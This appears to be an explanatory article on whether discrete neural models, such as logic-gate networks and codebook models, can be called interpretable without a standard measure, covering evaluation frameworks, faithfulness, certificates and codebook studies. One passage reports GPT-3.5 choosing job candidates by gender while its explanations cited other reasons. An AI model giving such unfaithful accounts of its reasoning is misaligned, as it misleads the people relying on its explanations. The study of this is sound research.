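# Validating claims that a model is interpretable when there is no standard measure of interpretability

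## What it means to claim that a model is interpretable

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a modern model's general design and training procedure instead of writing its rules by hand. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model performs well, so the model may work without anyone knowing how. Many researchers therefore study such models after training. Others try to build models that people can understand from the start, often by making the parts discrete, so that the model computes with symbols from a fixed list or with logic gates such as AND and XOR instead of continuously varying numbers. Papers on discrete models regularly describe them as interpretable. There is no agreed measure for checking that description, so its value depends on what the researchers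 mean by it and what evidence they offer.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) make an unusually exact version of the claim in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*. Their algorithm, MACCHIATO, starts from part of a truth table, which lists the correct yes-or-no output for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. It infers a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from the available rows (a two-input XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1), then compiles the circuit into a neural network. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the network computes exactly what the circuit computes, and describe models of this kind as interpretable by construction.

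They claim to certify only that identifiable neurons, or small groups of them, carry out the gates, not that each neuron means something on its own. They have no theorem about whether people find the gates easy to understand, so they appeal to psychological research, which suggests that AND is basic to ordinary reasoning and that English speakers often take "or" as XOR, as in an offer of coffee or tea. They leave out majority gates partly because people verify "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than "all" or "some".

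Other papers use "interpretable" more loosely. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) attributes an interpretable structure to networks that learn IF-THEN rules built from AND, OR and NOT. *LILogic Net* (2025), in its conclusion, describes a gate network built for fast hardware as "efficient, interpretable, and hardware-friendly". *Probing the Latent World* (2026) makes a similar argument for symbols, that giving two video clips the same symbol amounts to a checkable claim that the clips are alike in whatever respect the symbols track. That respect still has to be identified.

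### Units, explanations and interventions

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, until the last layer produces the output. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are the network's internal state at that layer. Researchers write this state as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand unlabeled numbers. A unit is any single part of the network that someone tries to interpret, such as a neuron (one entry in the vector), a symbol or a gate.

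To interpret a unit is to explain, in words or logic, what it responds to or does, and to give grounds for believing the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal case, a neuron whose activity is high whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Watching the neuron would establish what it responds to but not what it does, since the rest of the network might not use its output. So in the ideal case, changing the neuron's value while the model runs must also shift the output towards or away from blue-related content, as the explanation predicts. Real neurons are seldom this simple. Many respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer, which is one reason researchers looked for better units.

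Lindsey and colleagues ran an intervention that Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take as the best available standard. The researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a unit associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that unit and activated one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation that the model reached "Austin" by way of Texas had been wrong, the swap would probably have exposed it. Šekrst and Geld caution that the units belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate the model, although the changed answer came from the model itself.

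### Lipton's senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished several possible meanings. One group of these meanings concerns transparency, or how the model works.

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. In Lipton's strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Researchers also use the word for how well someone given the model, or an explanation, can predict what the model or unit will do, which is easier to test. Lipton distinguished the size of a model from the length of the calculation for one input, because a large decision tree may need only a short path from root to leaf. Gate networks generally have no such shortcut, since every gate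 runs on every input. The gate networks that *LILogic Net* lists for recognising handwritten digits range from 18 thousand to 1.27 million gates. At one gate a second, a person would need five hours to work through the smallest for a single image, and nearly fifteen days without a break for the largest. Lipton had already made the general point that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

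*Decomposability* requires an intuitive explanation of every input, parameter and calculation. A node in a decision tree, for example, might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Gate models look strongest here, because each gate computes a function that anyone can write down in full. But Lipton insisted that the inputs have to make sense too. "Diabetic AND over sixty" describes a patient, but it is hard to see what anyone would learn from the XOR of two pixels from opposite corners of an image, even though it is equally precise.

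*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but they generally cannot prove this for deep networks. MACCHIATO has some algorithmic transparency because, under stated conditions, one version has a proven bound on the share of the truth table that the learned network gets wrong. The bound falls with the square root of the number of rows observed. A reader could accept the proof and still be unable to follow a large circuit that the procedure produced.

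Lipton distinguished these forms of transparency from *post-hoc explanation*, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. Examples are a sentence justifying a decision, a map of the influential pixels, or a set of similar past cases. People explain themselves this way, though human brains aren't transparent in any of Lipton's senses. Lipton advised that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition. A researcher can show a form of transparency directly, but a post-hoc explanation needs a stated objective and evidence that it meets that objective.

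### Who does the checking

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. It sorts evaluations by how close they come to testing real people on real tasks.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests the explanation with its intended users. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives the example of software that marks fractures in X-rays, which radiologists would try out on the job. *Human-grounded* evaluation also tests with people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. In forward simulation, for instance, a participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and scores a proxy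 such as the depth of a decision tree, with shallower trees scoring better.

The proxy is easy to measure, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated either the class of model or the proxy. A paper that offers a low gate count as evidence of interpretability therefore relies on an earlier experiment showing that people understand small circuits of that kind better than large ones. Without that experiment, a low gate count shows only that the circuit is small.

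### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflate the two. They gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of the model's reasons. If the account is false, it is more harmful when it is convincing.

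In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender. Matton and colleagues score explanations by estimating how much changing each fact in a question shifts the model's answers, counting how often the explanations treat that fact as a reason, and correlating the two.

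An explanation can be useful without being even roughly faithful to how a model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though no highlight would reflect how the system decided. People also can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because they would already need to understand the model, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation.

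If a discrete model is a logical formula, the formula is a faithful account of the model. But people usually also interpret its parts. They say that a gate detects loops in handwritten digits, or that a symbol means "wheel", and these labels can be as plausible and as wrong as any other explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treated "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking by the same methods as other claims of interpretability.

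Šekrst and Geld describe a subtler way for a label to be wrong. They examined a system in which one network turns an internal state into English and another turns the English back into a state, with training that rewards a close match to the original. The English can identify the state well enough for the second network to reconstruct it, as a serial number identifies an engine, but still misdescribe what the state does.

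### What a standard measure would have to provide

A test is any procedure whose outcome could count against a claim, such as swapping Texas for California. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which different groups can run on different systems. A measure assigns values to a property so that models can be compared by how much of it they have. Benchmark scores measure interpretability only if doing well on the tasks reflects being interpretable. This is a question of construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. AI benchmarks in general often lack it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of their subject or no definition at all.

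In JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, the entry *2.1 measurement* lists what measuring presupposes: a description of the quantity suited to the intended use, a procedure, and a calibrated system that follows the procedure. The entry also excludes properties that have no magnitude, so a bare verdict of "interpretable" would not count as a measurement. A standard measure of interpretability would need an agreed quantity, a procedure that other laboratories could repeat, and scores that mean the same thing from one model to the next. Even a validated test can fail to meet the last requirement. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of children taking an intelligence test in a language that some of them do not speak.

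Researchers have not agreed on which quantity "interpretability" refers to. The survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* found papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) still regard it as an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable. They propose a theory whose constraints also serve as metrics, but they define interpretability relative to a particular user, so different assumptions about the user yield a different theory.

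Procedures for assessing interpretability also vary. Lacking an accepted metric, *xMICD* (2026), which concerns ways of representing medical diagnosis codes, grades properties such as "readable" and "trackable" as present, partially present or absent. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that many regard user studies as the gold standard, but that they are expensive, prone to bias and hard to compare. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed incompatible metrics among the field's persistent problems. As a starting point, they proposed a framework with five dimensions (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability), but acknowledged that other metrics might be equally good and that the framework's thresholds may lack a theoretical basis.

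Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, decided that they could not compare scores across different types of model. They compared linear models with one another by counting non-zero coefficients, and trees with one another by counting nodes. Nobody has established how many coefficients are equivalent to one node, or how to convert either into gates or symbols.

### Five questions in place of one

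Interpretability has no common scale, so the claim that a discrete model is interpretable is easier to check as separate questions. There are at least five, and answering one well does not answer the others.

A unit can be discrete without standing for one thing. For example, a symbol that appears for wheels, windows and certain kinds of shadow is discrete, but no single word describes it.

Does a symbol in the model represent what its name says? Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model with a symbol called "size" whose score goes down when an apple gets bigger. The symbol may track something consistently, but not what the user means by size.

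More than one reading of a neuron can fit the same data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could mean "doctor" or "male", and both readings fit the training data. If it means "doctor", the model is biased, but if it means "male", the model may not be.

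A claim that a model is interpretable can mean that people can use it in their reasoning. A rule with a thousand conditions joined by AND may have one exact, correctly labelled meaning and still be too long for anyone to reason with.

Evidence that a model is interpretable should exceed what a random system would give. People are good at finding patterns, and so are the language models that now write many of the labels for a network's units. If the units of an untrained network get equally convincing labels at the same rate, the labels are no evidence that training produced anything meaningful. Barez and colleagues list the lack of such baselines, including random activations, as a common fault in the field's evaluations.

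## Why discrete does not mean interpretable

A discrete model is not necessarily interpretable. Discreteness concerns which values a unit can take and what it computes from them, and this alone doesn't establish that anyone understands the result. Yet papers on discrete models often give discreteness as the reason a model is interpretable. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a trained network of logic gates as one "whose decisions can be interpreted directly". *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) calls such networks "inherently interpretable", on the grounds that training produces a formula people can read, so nobody needs a separate and possibly unreliable explanation method. Discreteness does have real advantages, which are easier to identify after seeing how engineers make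 a network discrete.

### How a network gets codes

A codebook is a list of vectors, called codes, that the network learns in training. At a layer with a codebook, the network compares its internal state with every code and passes on the closest code instead of the state, discarding any difference between the two.

The symbol that a state receives depends partly on how the designer chooses to define the "closest" code. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) uses straight-line distance. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Their network passes on the sum of the *k* most similar codes. Suppose the state is (3, 1) and the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). The cosine similarities are about 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89, so with *k* = 1 the network passes on (1, 0), and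 with *k* = 2 it passes on (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2). By straight-line distance, the closest code is (2, 2).

The number of codes in use at once, *k*, matters too. With 10,000 codes and *k* = 1, the codebook has 10,000 possible outputs, and a team could in principle examine each one. With *k* = 8, there are roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible combinations, which is far too many to list, even though each code is still either on or off.

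Training doesn't usually reward codes for meaning anything to people. Tamkin and colleagues trained an existing language model further to predict text as well as before and to keep the codes close to the states they replace. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains a codebook so that a second network can reconstruct a language model's states from the codes. Its premise that words with the same code will have similar meanings is reasonable, since a model can benefit from representing similar words similarly, but it needs testing. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, the codes stand for written reasoning that the system has turned into images, and their readability comes from a text-recognition decoder that turns them back into text.

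### How a network gets gates

A logic gate with two binary inputs has four possible input pairs and outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR and two constants that ignore their inputs. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) presented a practical way to train large networks of such gates. The goal was speed, and one of the networks could classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

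Networks are usually trained by many tiny adjustments, but no tiny adjustment can change AND into OR. Petersen and colleagues therefore made the inputs and gates continuous during training. The inputs *a* and *b* can be any numbers from 0 to 1, treated as probabilities, and each gate outputs the probability that its answer would be 1 if the inputs were independent. AND becomes *ab*, OR becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. Each unit computes all 16 functions and outputs their weighted average. Training adjusts the weights, which add up to 1, and afterwards each unit keeps only the function with the largest weight.

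Suppose a unit has inputs *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, with weights of 0.7 on AND and 0.3 on OR. AND gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and OR gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.98, so the unit outputs 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.798. When training ends, the unit becomes a plain AND and loses its share of OR. For inputs of exactly 1 and 0, the mixture would have output 0.3, but the AND outputs 0.

Replacing each unit's mix of gates with its heaviest gate may have little effect on accuracy in practice. Petersen and colleagues found that most units settled on one gate during training, and that this final step changed accuracy on handwritten digits by less than 0.1%. But the heaviest gate may not be the right one for the task. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that a network can be optimal in its continuous form, with nearly all of each unit's weight on a single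 gate, and still turn into a discrete network that is worse than the best available one by a fixed amount. In Gerlach's experiments on image classifiers, how evenly a unit spread its weight over the gates had little relation to how much the error changed when the unit switched to its heaviest gate. Someone who reads the finished circuit can therefore rely on the label AND as a description of what a unit now computes, but can't infer from it that the task needed an AND at that point.

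Two other features of the original design affect how interpretable it is. Petersen and colleagues wired each gate to two randomly chosen units in the previous layer and never changed the wiring, so chance determines which pixels a gate combines. The network also has a group of output gates for each digit, for example 1,000 gates split evenly among the ten digits, and it chooses the digit whose group outputs the most 1s, so no single gate represents "seven". This comparison of counts is close to the "more than half" judgements that Ghoukasian and Kratsios left out of their circuits because people find them harder.

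### Four properties

People who call a discrete model interpretable may have any of four properties in mind:

- Its units take few values.
- Each unit performs a readable operation, one that a person can write down exactly and say in words.
- The inputs and outputs of the units mean something to the person reading.
- The whole is small enough to follow.

Codes and gates guarantee the first property, at least for individual units, and gates also provide the second. The other two must come from elsewhere. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) makes meaning part of its definition of interpretability by requiring explanations to use terms from knowledge of the subject. For images, it contrasts raw pixels with visual concepts such as colours, materials and parts of objects.

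Some awkward cases show how easily the properties come apart.

| Case | Few values | Readable operation | Meaningful inputs and outputs | Small enough to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two unlabelled pixels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table with 20 named yes-or-no inputs | Yes | Yes, row by row | Yes | No |
| Hash code of a document | Yes, bit by bit | Only in small steps | Input only | No |
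| Decision tree with 5,000 nodes, on medical measurements | Yes, at each node | Yes | Yes | One path only |
| Source code of an operating system | No | Yes | Mostly | No |

A lookup table with 20 binary inputs has 1,048,576 rows, and anyone who can find the right row will predict the output perfectly. Yet they may learn nothing general from the table, such as which inputs matter or what would have to change for the output to be different. A lookup table could therefore get a perfect score on a test that only measures how well people predict a model's output.

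A hash function turns a document into a short string of bits, or code. The same document always gets the same code, but with the usual kind of hash function, changing one letter produces an unrelated code. So a code can be discrete, exact and consistent while revealing nothing about the document's content. Learned codes are more likely to be interpretable because states that the network treats as similar tend to share a code, but people may not recognise that similarity.

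Zhang and colleagues count both the Linux source code and a deep decision tree as interpretable, while conceding that the code might overwhelm a developer. Neither would qualify under Lipton's strict sense of simulatability. They disagree about whether size should count, and each has a point. Programmers can work on Linux largely because its functions have names and defined jobs, so a person can understand one part and take the rest on trust. The gates of a trained network have no such names. Linux also shows that people can understand units that take many values, since variables in ordinary programs can take billions. Zhang and colleagues also count a linear model with meaningful inputs as interpretable, though its values are continuous.

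Units can lack meaning even when each one has an exact definition. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) describes a logical function by its Boolean Fourier coefficients, and calls them interpretable because mathematics defines each one in advance. A coefficient measures how closely the function tracks the parity of some set of inputs, meaning whether an odd number of them are on. This may be what an engineer wants to know about an electronic circuit, but a doctor considering seven symptoms has no concept of a patient with an odd number of them.

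A model made of logic gates is not necessarily interpretable. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) points out that all digital hardware takes the form of logic gate networks, one level above the transistors. Any neural network that runs on a chip is therefore already running as logic gates, and if that made a model interpretable, every model in use would be interpretable. The paper's best network needs 61 million gates, far too many for a person to work through, to sort small photographs into ten classes with 86.29% accuracy.

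Translating a model into logic gates can even make it harder to read. *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020) converts a single neuron with four inputs (a patient's blood pressure, haemoglobin, urea and creatinine) into a circuit of AND and NOT gates with 134 nodes, even though the numbers have only four bits each. The original neuron was a weighted sum of the four measurements, which a doctor could quickly understand. The paper notes that people can read such circuits, but that this is not usually why people derive them, unless the logic is small.

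### Renumbering the codes

Researchers usually refer to a code by its position in the codebook. For instance, Tamkin and colleagues describe code 2543, which responds to the 0 in the number 40. The index 2543 carries no meaning, although it looks like a symbol, and this can be proved briefly.

The network passes on the sum of the *k* codes most similar to its current state. Shuffling the codebook changes the codes' positions but not their vectors. Similarity depends only on the code and state vectors, so the network selects the same *k* codes, leaving aside exact ties. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the network passes on the same vector and everything after that point is unchanged. In some models, a later component looks codes up by number. Shuffling that component's list in the same way keeps the model's behaviour unchanged.

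A code's number is an arbitrary label, so a published list of code numbers does not by itself interpret anything. Code 7 could be renumbered 2543 and do the same work. Codes 17 and 18 need not have anything in common, unlike neighbouring shoe sizes. If two laboratories each train the same model, the same number will generally refer to different things in the two copies, so the laboratories have to match codes by their vectors or by what the codes do.

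A code may be meaningful even though its number is arbitrary. Finding its meaning requires experiments that show which inputs activate it and how the rest of the network uses it. Gates have an advantage because "AND" describes a gate's function wherever the gate is in the list. But "AND" only relates the gate's output to its inputs, and if those inputs are other unnamed gates, we still don't know what they stand for.

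### What the Boolean certificates prove

Two papers from 2026 call Boolean networks interpretable and also offer mathematical certificates. The certificates are exact, but they cover less than the word "interpretable" suggests.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios's certificate for MACCHIATO is a proof that the network computes exactly what the learned circuit computes. The proof gives each gate its own small group of ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a two-input AND, let *s* be the sum of the inputs. One neuron computes max(0, *s* − 1), another max(0, *s* − 2), and the group outputs the first minus the second. This is 1 − 0 = 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Similar groups carry out the other gates.

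An exact match between circuit and network is a strong result. Researchers who look for a circuit inside an ordinary trained network may find more than one that fits, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found for a small network that computes XOR. MACCHIATO at least supplies one circuit that is correct by construction.

The certificate from Ghoukasian and Kratsios covers only inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Given 0.9 and 0.8, the AND group outputs 0.7, and they attach no logical meaning to that value. They suggest using the finished network as a starting point for further training, but warn that the certificate may no longer hold afterward. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the circuit computes the right function, and it was equally exact in two experiments with very different accuracy. In one, with 23 inputs, the learned networks were correct on only 60.7% of the truth table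 on average, where guessing would get about half, while ordinarily trained networks of the same depth and width reached 93.2%. In the other, where the procedure could consider all the relevant inputs together, its networks scored 99.3%, against 72.7% for ordinarily trained ones.

In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) describe a model made of adjustable probabilities for choosing wires and gates. They prove that a circuit drawn from the model is always a valid circuit of two-input gates, whatever the probabilities. The guarantee therefore also holds before training, when the probabilities are random and the model has learned nothing. The valid circuits count as interpretable by definition, since Li and colleagues ask for circuits that are "simple and interpretable" and explain that they mean circuits whose gates have two inputs and one output.

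Li and colleagues also introduce a score, *Boolean neuronal representability*, which is the share of a model's units that take at most two different values over all possible yes-or-no inputs. Their own model scores 1.000, while ordinary ReLU networks that were slightly more accurate on the same tasks score about 0.2. They call the difference an interpretability gap.

The score seems to measure only whether something is Boolean. By the paper's own account, every Boolean function scores 1, and so do networks of threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1. A circuit that computes a hash code would also score 1. A unit that always outputs the same value passes, but one that counts how many of two boxes someone has ticked fails because it can output 0, 1 or 2, even though it is easy to explain. The score also conflicts with the other certificate. In MACCHIATO, one of the two neurons that make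 up a two-input OR adds the inputs, so it also takes three values and would fail, even though it belongs to a group with a proven logical function.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not test whether a unit behaves like a particular gate, and they ran a further check on the ordinary networks. They converted each neuron's output to 1 if it was at least as high as when all inputs are 0, and to 0 otherwise, then looked for a two-input gate that matched. In the first layer, 46% to 48% of neurons matched some gate of the inputs exactly, but most of these matches were with the constant that always outputs 1. The match rate is therefore weak evidence that the gap is much smaller. The conversion probably explains many of the constants, because a ReLU neuron's output never falls below 0, so any neuron that outputs 0 when all inputs are 0 becomes a constant 1. Li and colleagues conclude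 that the two-value score should remain the main certificate, but constants pass that score too.

They also report that their circuits, written out as formulas, averaged 9.8 symbols, compared with 11.8 for the formulas that generated the tasks. They caution that this reflects a preference for shorter versions of the same logic and is no advantage in meaning. The other measures don't capture meaning either. If someone replaced the name of every input with a random string, a doctor could no longer make sense of the circuit, but its accuracy, two-value score, gate matches and formula length would stay the same.

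### What discreteness does provide

Discreteness is still useful because it allows complete answers to certain questions about a model, where a continuous model would usually allow only samples and estimates.

One advantage of discrete inputs is that every combination can be listed. A table of four rows describes everything a two-input gate can do. For a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can run all 1,048,576 cases and find exactly how often a given input changes the answer. Each further input doubles the work, so this is impossible in practice for images but realistic for a short medical checklist. Codes offer a more modest version of this advantage because researchers can count them. *Probing the Latent World* argues that this allows ordinary statistical tests of a model's internal content, such as whether some codes appear more often with one kind of video than another.

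Circuits also allow exact verification. A SAT solver is a program that either finds inputs that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* proposes using such solvers on circuits learned from clinical data. A hospital could check whether the circuit would ever classify a patient with dangerously low haemoglobin as low-risk. If the solver proved that it never would, the proof would cover every patient the inputs can describe. The solver may be unable to handle very large circuits, but when it works, nobody has to read the circuit. Exact verification is therefore a reason to prefer a discrete model whether or not it is interpretable.

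The biggest advantage of discrete codes for interpreting a model may be that no code is partly active. Tamkin and colleagues observe that in a continuous network no feature is ever fully off. A neuron may seem to respond to only one topic, but its faint activity elsewhere could carry information that later layers use, and an explanation based on its strongest responses would miss this. A code that the network hasn't selected contributes nothing, so a list of the selected codes fully describes what the codebook passes on.

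But it is complete only for that codebook. In the larger language model that Tamkin and colleagues studied most closely, the codebooks sat on the attention heads, the components that move information between words, and the rest of the network stayed continuous. Adding the codebooks also lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of text from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model well under half its size.

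Reading a network as a circuit has sometimes been useful. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (2020) describes networks trained to sort images of handwritten digits into two groups, and breaks their computation into simpler classifiers joined by logic. In one network, the circuit included a component that handled fours. The final classifier put all the fours it had trained on in the right group but misplaced 45% of new ones, which accounted for most of the network's errors on new images. It had memorised its training fours. Because the circuit showed where, that component could be replaced without changing the rest. The logic helped to locate the fault, but someone first had to look at which images the component accepted to recognise that it handled fours.

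## Whether a learned code stands for one thing

To work out what a code stands for, researchers usually collect inputs that activate it and look for something they have in common. A code that activates around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" may have to do with fire. But people can find a shared theme in almost any short list, so finding one gives only a hypothesis.

Two studies tested such hypotheses, with very different results. Tamkin and colleagues found codes that matched known states of an artificial machine almost perfectly. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) found that most codes in a game-playing agent matched nothing the researchers could identify.

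### A machine with 100 known states

Tamkin and colleagues generated training data with a machine that has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, it can move to ten others, chosen at random in advance and each equally likely. A run might begin 18, 00, 39. The network receives only single digits (1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9) and learns to predict the next one, so it must infer which state the machine is in. Because the researchers know the true state at every point, they can check whether any interpretation of a code is correct.

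They found codes that activated on the second digit of a particular state, and treated each one as a detector for that state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it detects. They compared each code with the neuron that best detected the same state. Neuron activations are continuous, so they set each neuron's threshold to match the code's recall, then compared precision. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons 70.5%.

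They also swapped codes while the network ran. If later layers rely on a code to identify state 40, replacing it with the code for state 18 should make the network predict the digits that can follow 18. Over 500 random swaps, the predictions moved, on average, almost all the way to those for the new state. This is strong evidence because the machine's rules determine in advance what the new predictions should be.

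However, the swap worked this well only when the researchers changed the codes in several layers at once. Changing one layer had a much smaller effect. The network therefore stores the state in several places, so state 40 has no single code.

In later layers, different states also share codes. One codebook in the last layer used only 247 codes, but the machine allows 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. The network selects exactly one code from that codebook for each digit, so some codes must cover several combinations. Combinations that share a code tend to have similar continuations, and Tamkin and colleagues speculate that the network merges them as it shifts from identifying the state to predicting what follows. Such a code may still stand for one thing, but it would be a prediction of what follows rather than a state.

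The analysed network was also much worse at its task than the same design without codebooks, producing valid moves 63.65% of the time compared with 96.77%.

### Ordinary text

Ordinary text has no list of true states to check codes against. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to two small language models, one trained on children's stories and the other on Wikipedia articles, and read examples of what activated the codes. The codes they describe include ones for months, names beginning with B, fire, and fighting. Some codes activate next to the relevant word instead of on it. The code for fighting, for instance, might activate on "the" but not on the adjacent "quarrel". Anyone checking that label has to decide how close to a relevant word an activation must be to count as a match.

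For a more quantitative test, they picked codes that seemed to have simple meanings and wrote a search pattern for each, such as a 2 followed by three digits for recent years. With the patterns as the answer key, the codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons. In the test on the machine, the answer key was the machine's states, which existed before anyone had looked at a code. Here the researchers wrote the answer key after choosing codes that looked interpretable, which they acknowledge may favour the codes. The result shows that some codes detect simple patterns well, but it can't show how many do.

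They also tried to steer the models. They selected codes that were active on more than half the words of some passage, kept those that seemed to track a topic, and switched them on while the model wrote. With the football codes on, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5%, and to 95% when those codes replaced all the others in their codebooks. So the codes influence what the model writes about, but the 47.5% came from 18 codes acting together, which is little evidence about any one of them. The scoring was also crude, because any text containing the word "game" counted as being about video games, and a report of a football match could easily contain it.

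### Codes in a game-playing agent

Eaton and colleagues studied an agent called IRIS playing Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS turns each picture of the game into a combination of codes from a list of 512. The decoder redraws the picture from the codes, and another part of the agent learns to predict how the game will change. If codes stand for things in the game, one might stand for water and another for stone.

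For each code in each picture, the test used Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap of the image regions most closely connected with that code. The researchers cut out the regions where the heatmap was strong, leaving out very small ones, and used ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to turn each crop into a vector, or embedding. Then they averaged the embeddings for each code and measured how similar each crop's embedding was to that average. If a code always picks out water, its crops should resemble one another and the similarity should be high. As a baseline, they did the same with randomly chosen crops.

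Most codes scored only slightly higher than the random crops. A few were fairly consistent, including codes for stone, grass, water and the numbers in the player's inventory, though even these had exceptions. When the researchers plotted the crops of the ten most consistent codes with at least 500 crops each, only some codes formed clear clusters, and some had more than one cluster.

The measurement method may account for part of this result. The researchers discarded the heatmaps that were completely empty, about 90% of the total, which left 205,231 heatmaps from 477 codes. Grad-CAM normally keeps only positive influence, so an empty heatmap doesn't mean that a code had no effect. The remaining heatmaps may therefore not be typical of how the agent uses its codes.

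It is also unclear what the heatmaps show. Eaton and colleagues say they show which regions led the agent to select a code, but computed them at the decoder, which receives the code after the agent selects it. The heatmaps may instead show which part of the picture the code helps to redraw.

ResNet50 is a further difficulty because it was trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, and Crafter's images are small and blocky. If ResNet50 barely distinguishes Crafter's grass from its sand, a code that responds only to grass will score much like a random selection of crops. The random baseline can't reveal this because it uses the same embeddings. One check would have been to use the game's records to find crops that show water, then measure how similar their ResNet50 embeddings are.

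The score also depends on the number of crops. If the cosine similarity between any two of *n* embeddings is 0, each one's similarity to their average is 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two crops and 0.1 for a hundred. A rarely used code can therefore look consistent even if its crops are unrelated, and a comparison with random crops is fair only if the groups are about the same size.

These problems make the exact number of consistent codes uncertain. They probably don't overturn the main finding, because the researchers also looked at the crops themselves and saw no common theme for most codes.

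### Why both results can hold

Giving each state its own code helps a network predict the 100-state machine, because the current state determines which digits can come next. A network that confuses state 40 with state 18 will predict badly. IRIS learns its codes by redrawing whole pictures, and Eaton and colleagues point out that nothing in this task requires one code per object. The agent can spread a tree over several codes and use the same codes in other combinations for a cow, as long as it redraws the picture correctly. In the same way, the letter "e" helps to spell "tree" and "sea" without standing for anything in either. Each part of the code also depends on the entire picture, because the encoder is deep enough for information from every region to reach it.

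Sparsity also affects whether a code stands for one thing. The network that learned the machine used one code at a time in each codebook, while IRIS describes each picture with a combination of codes. Eaton and colleagues looked for codes that became meaningful when they occurred together, but found only a few more examples.

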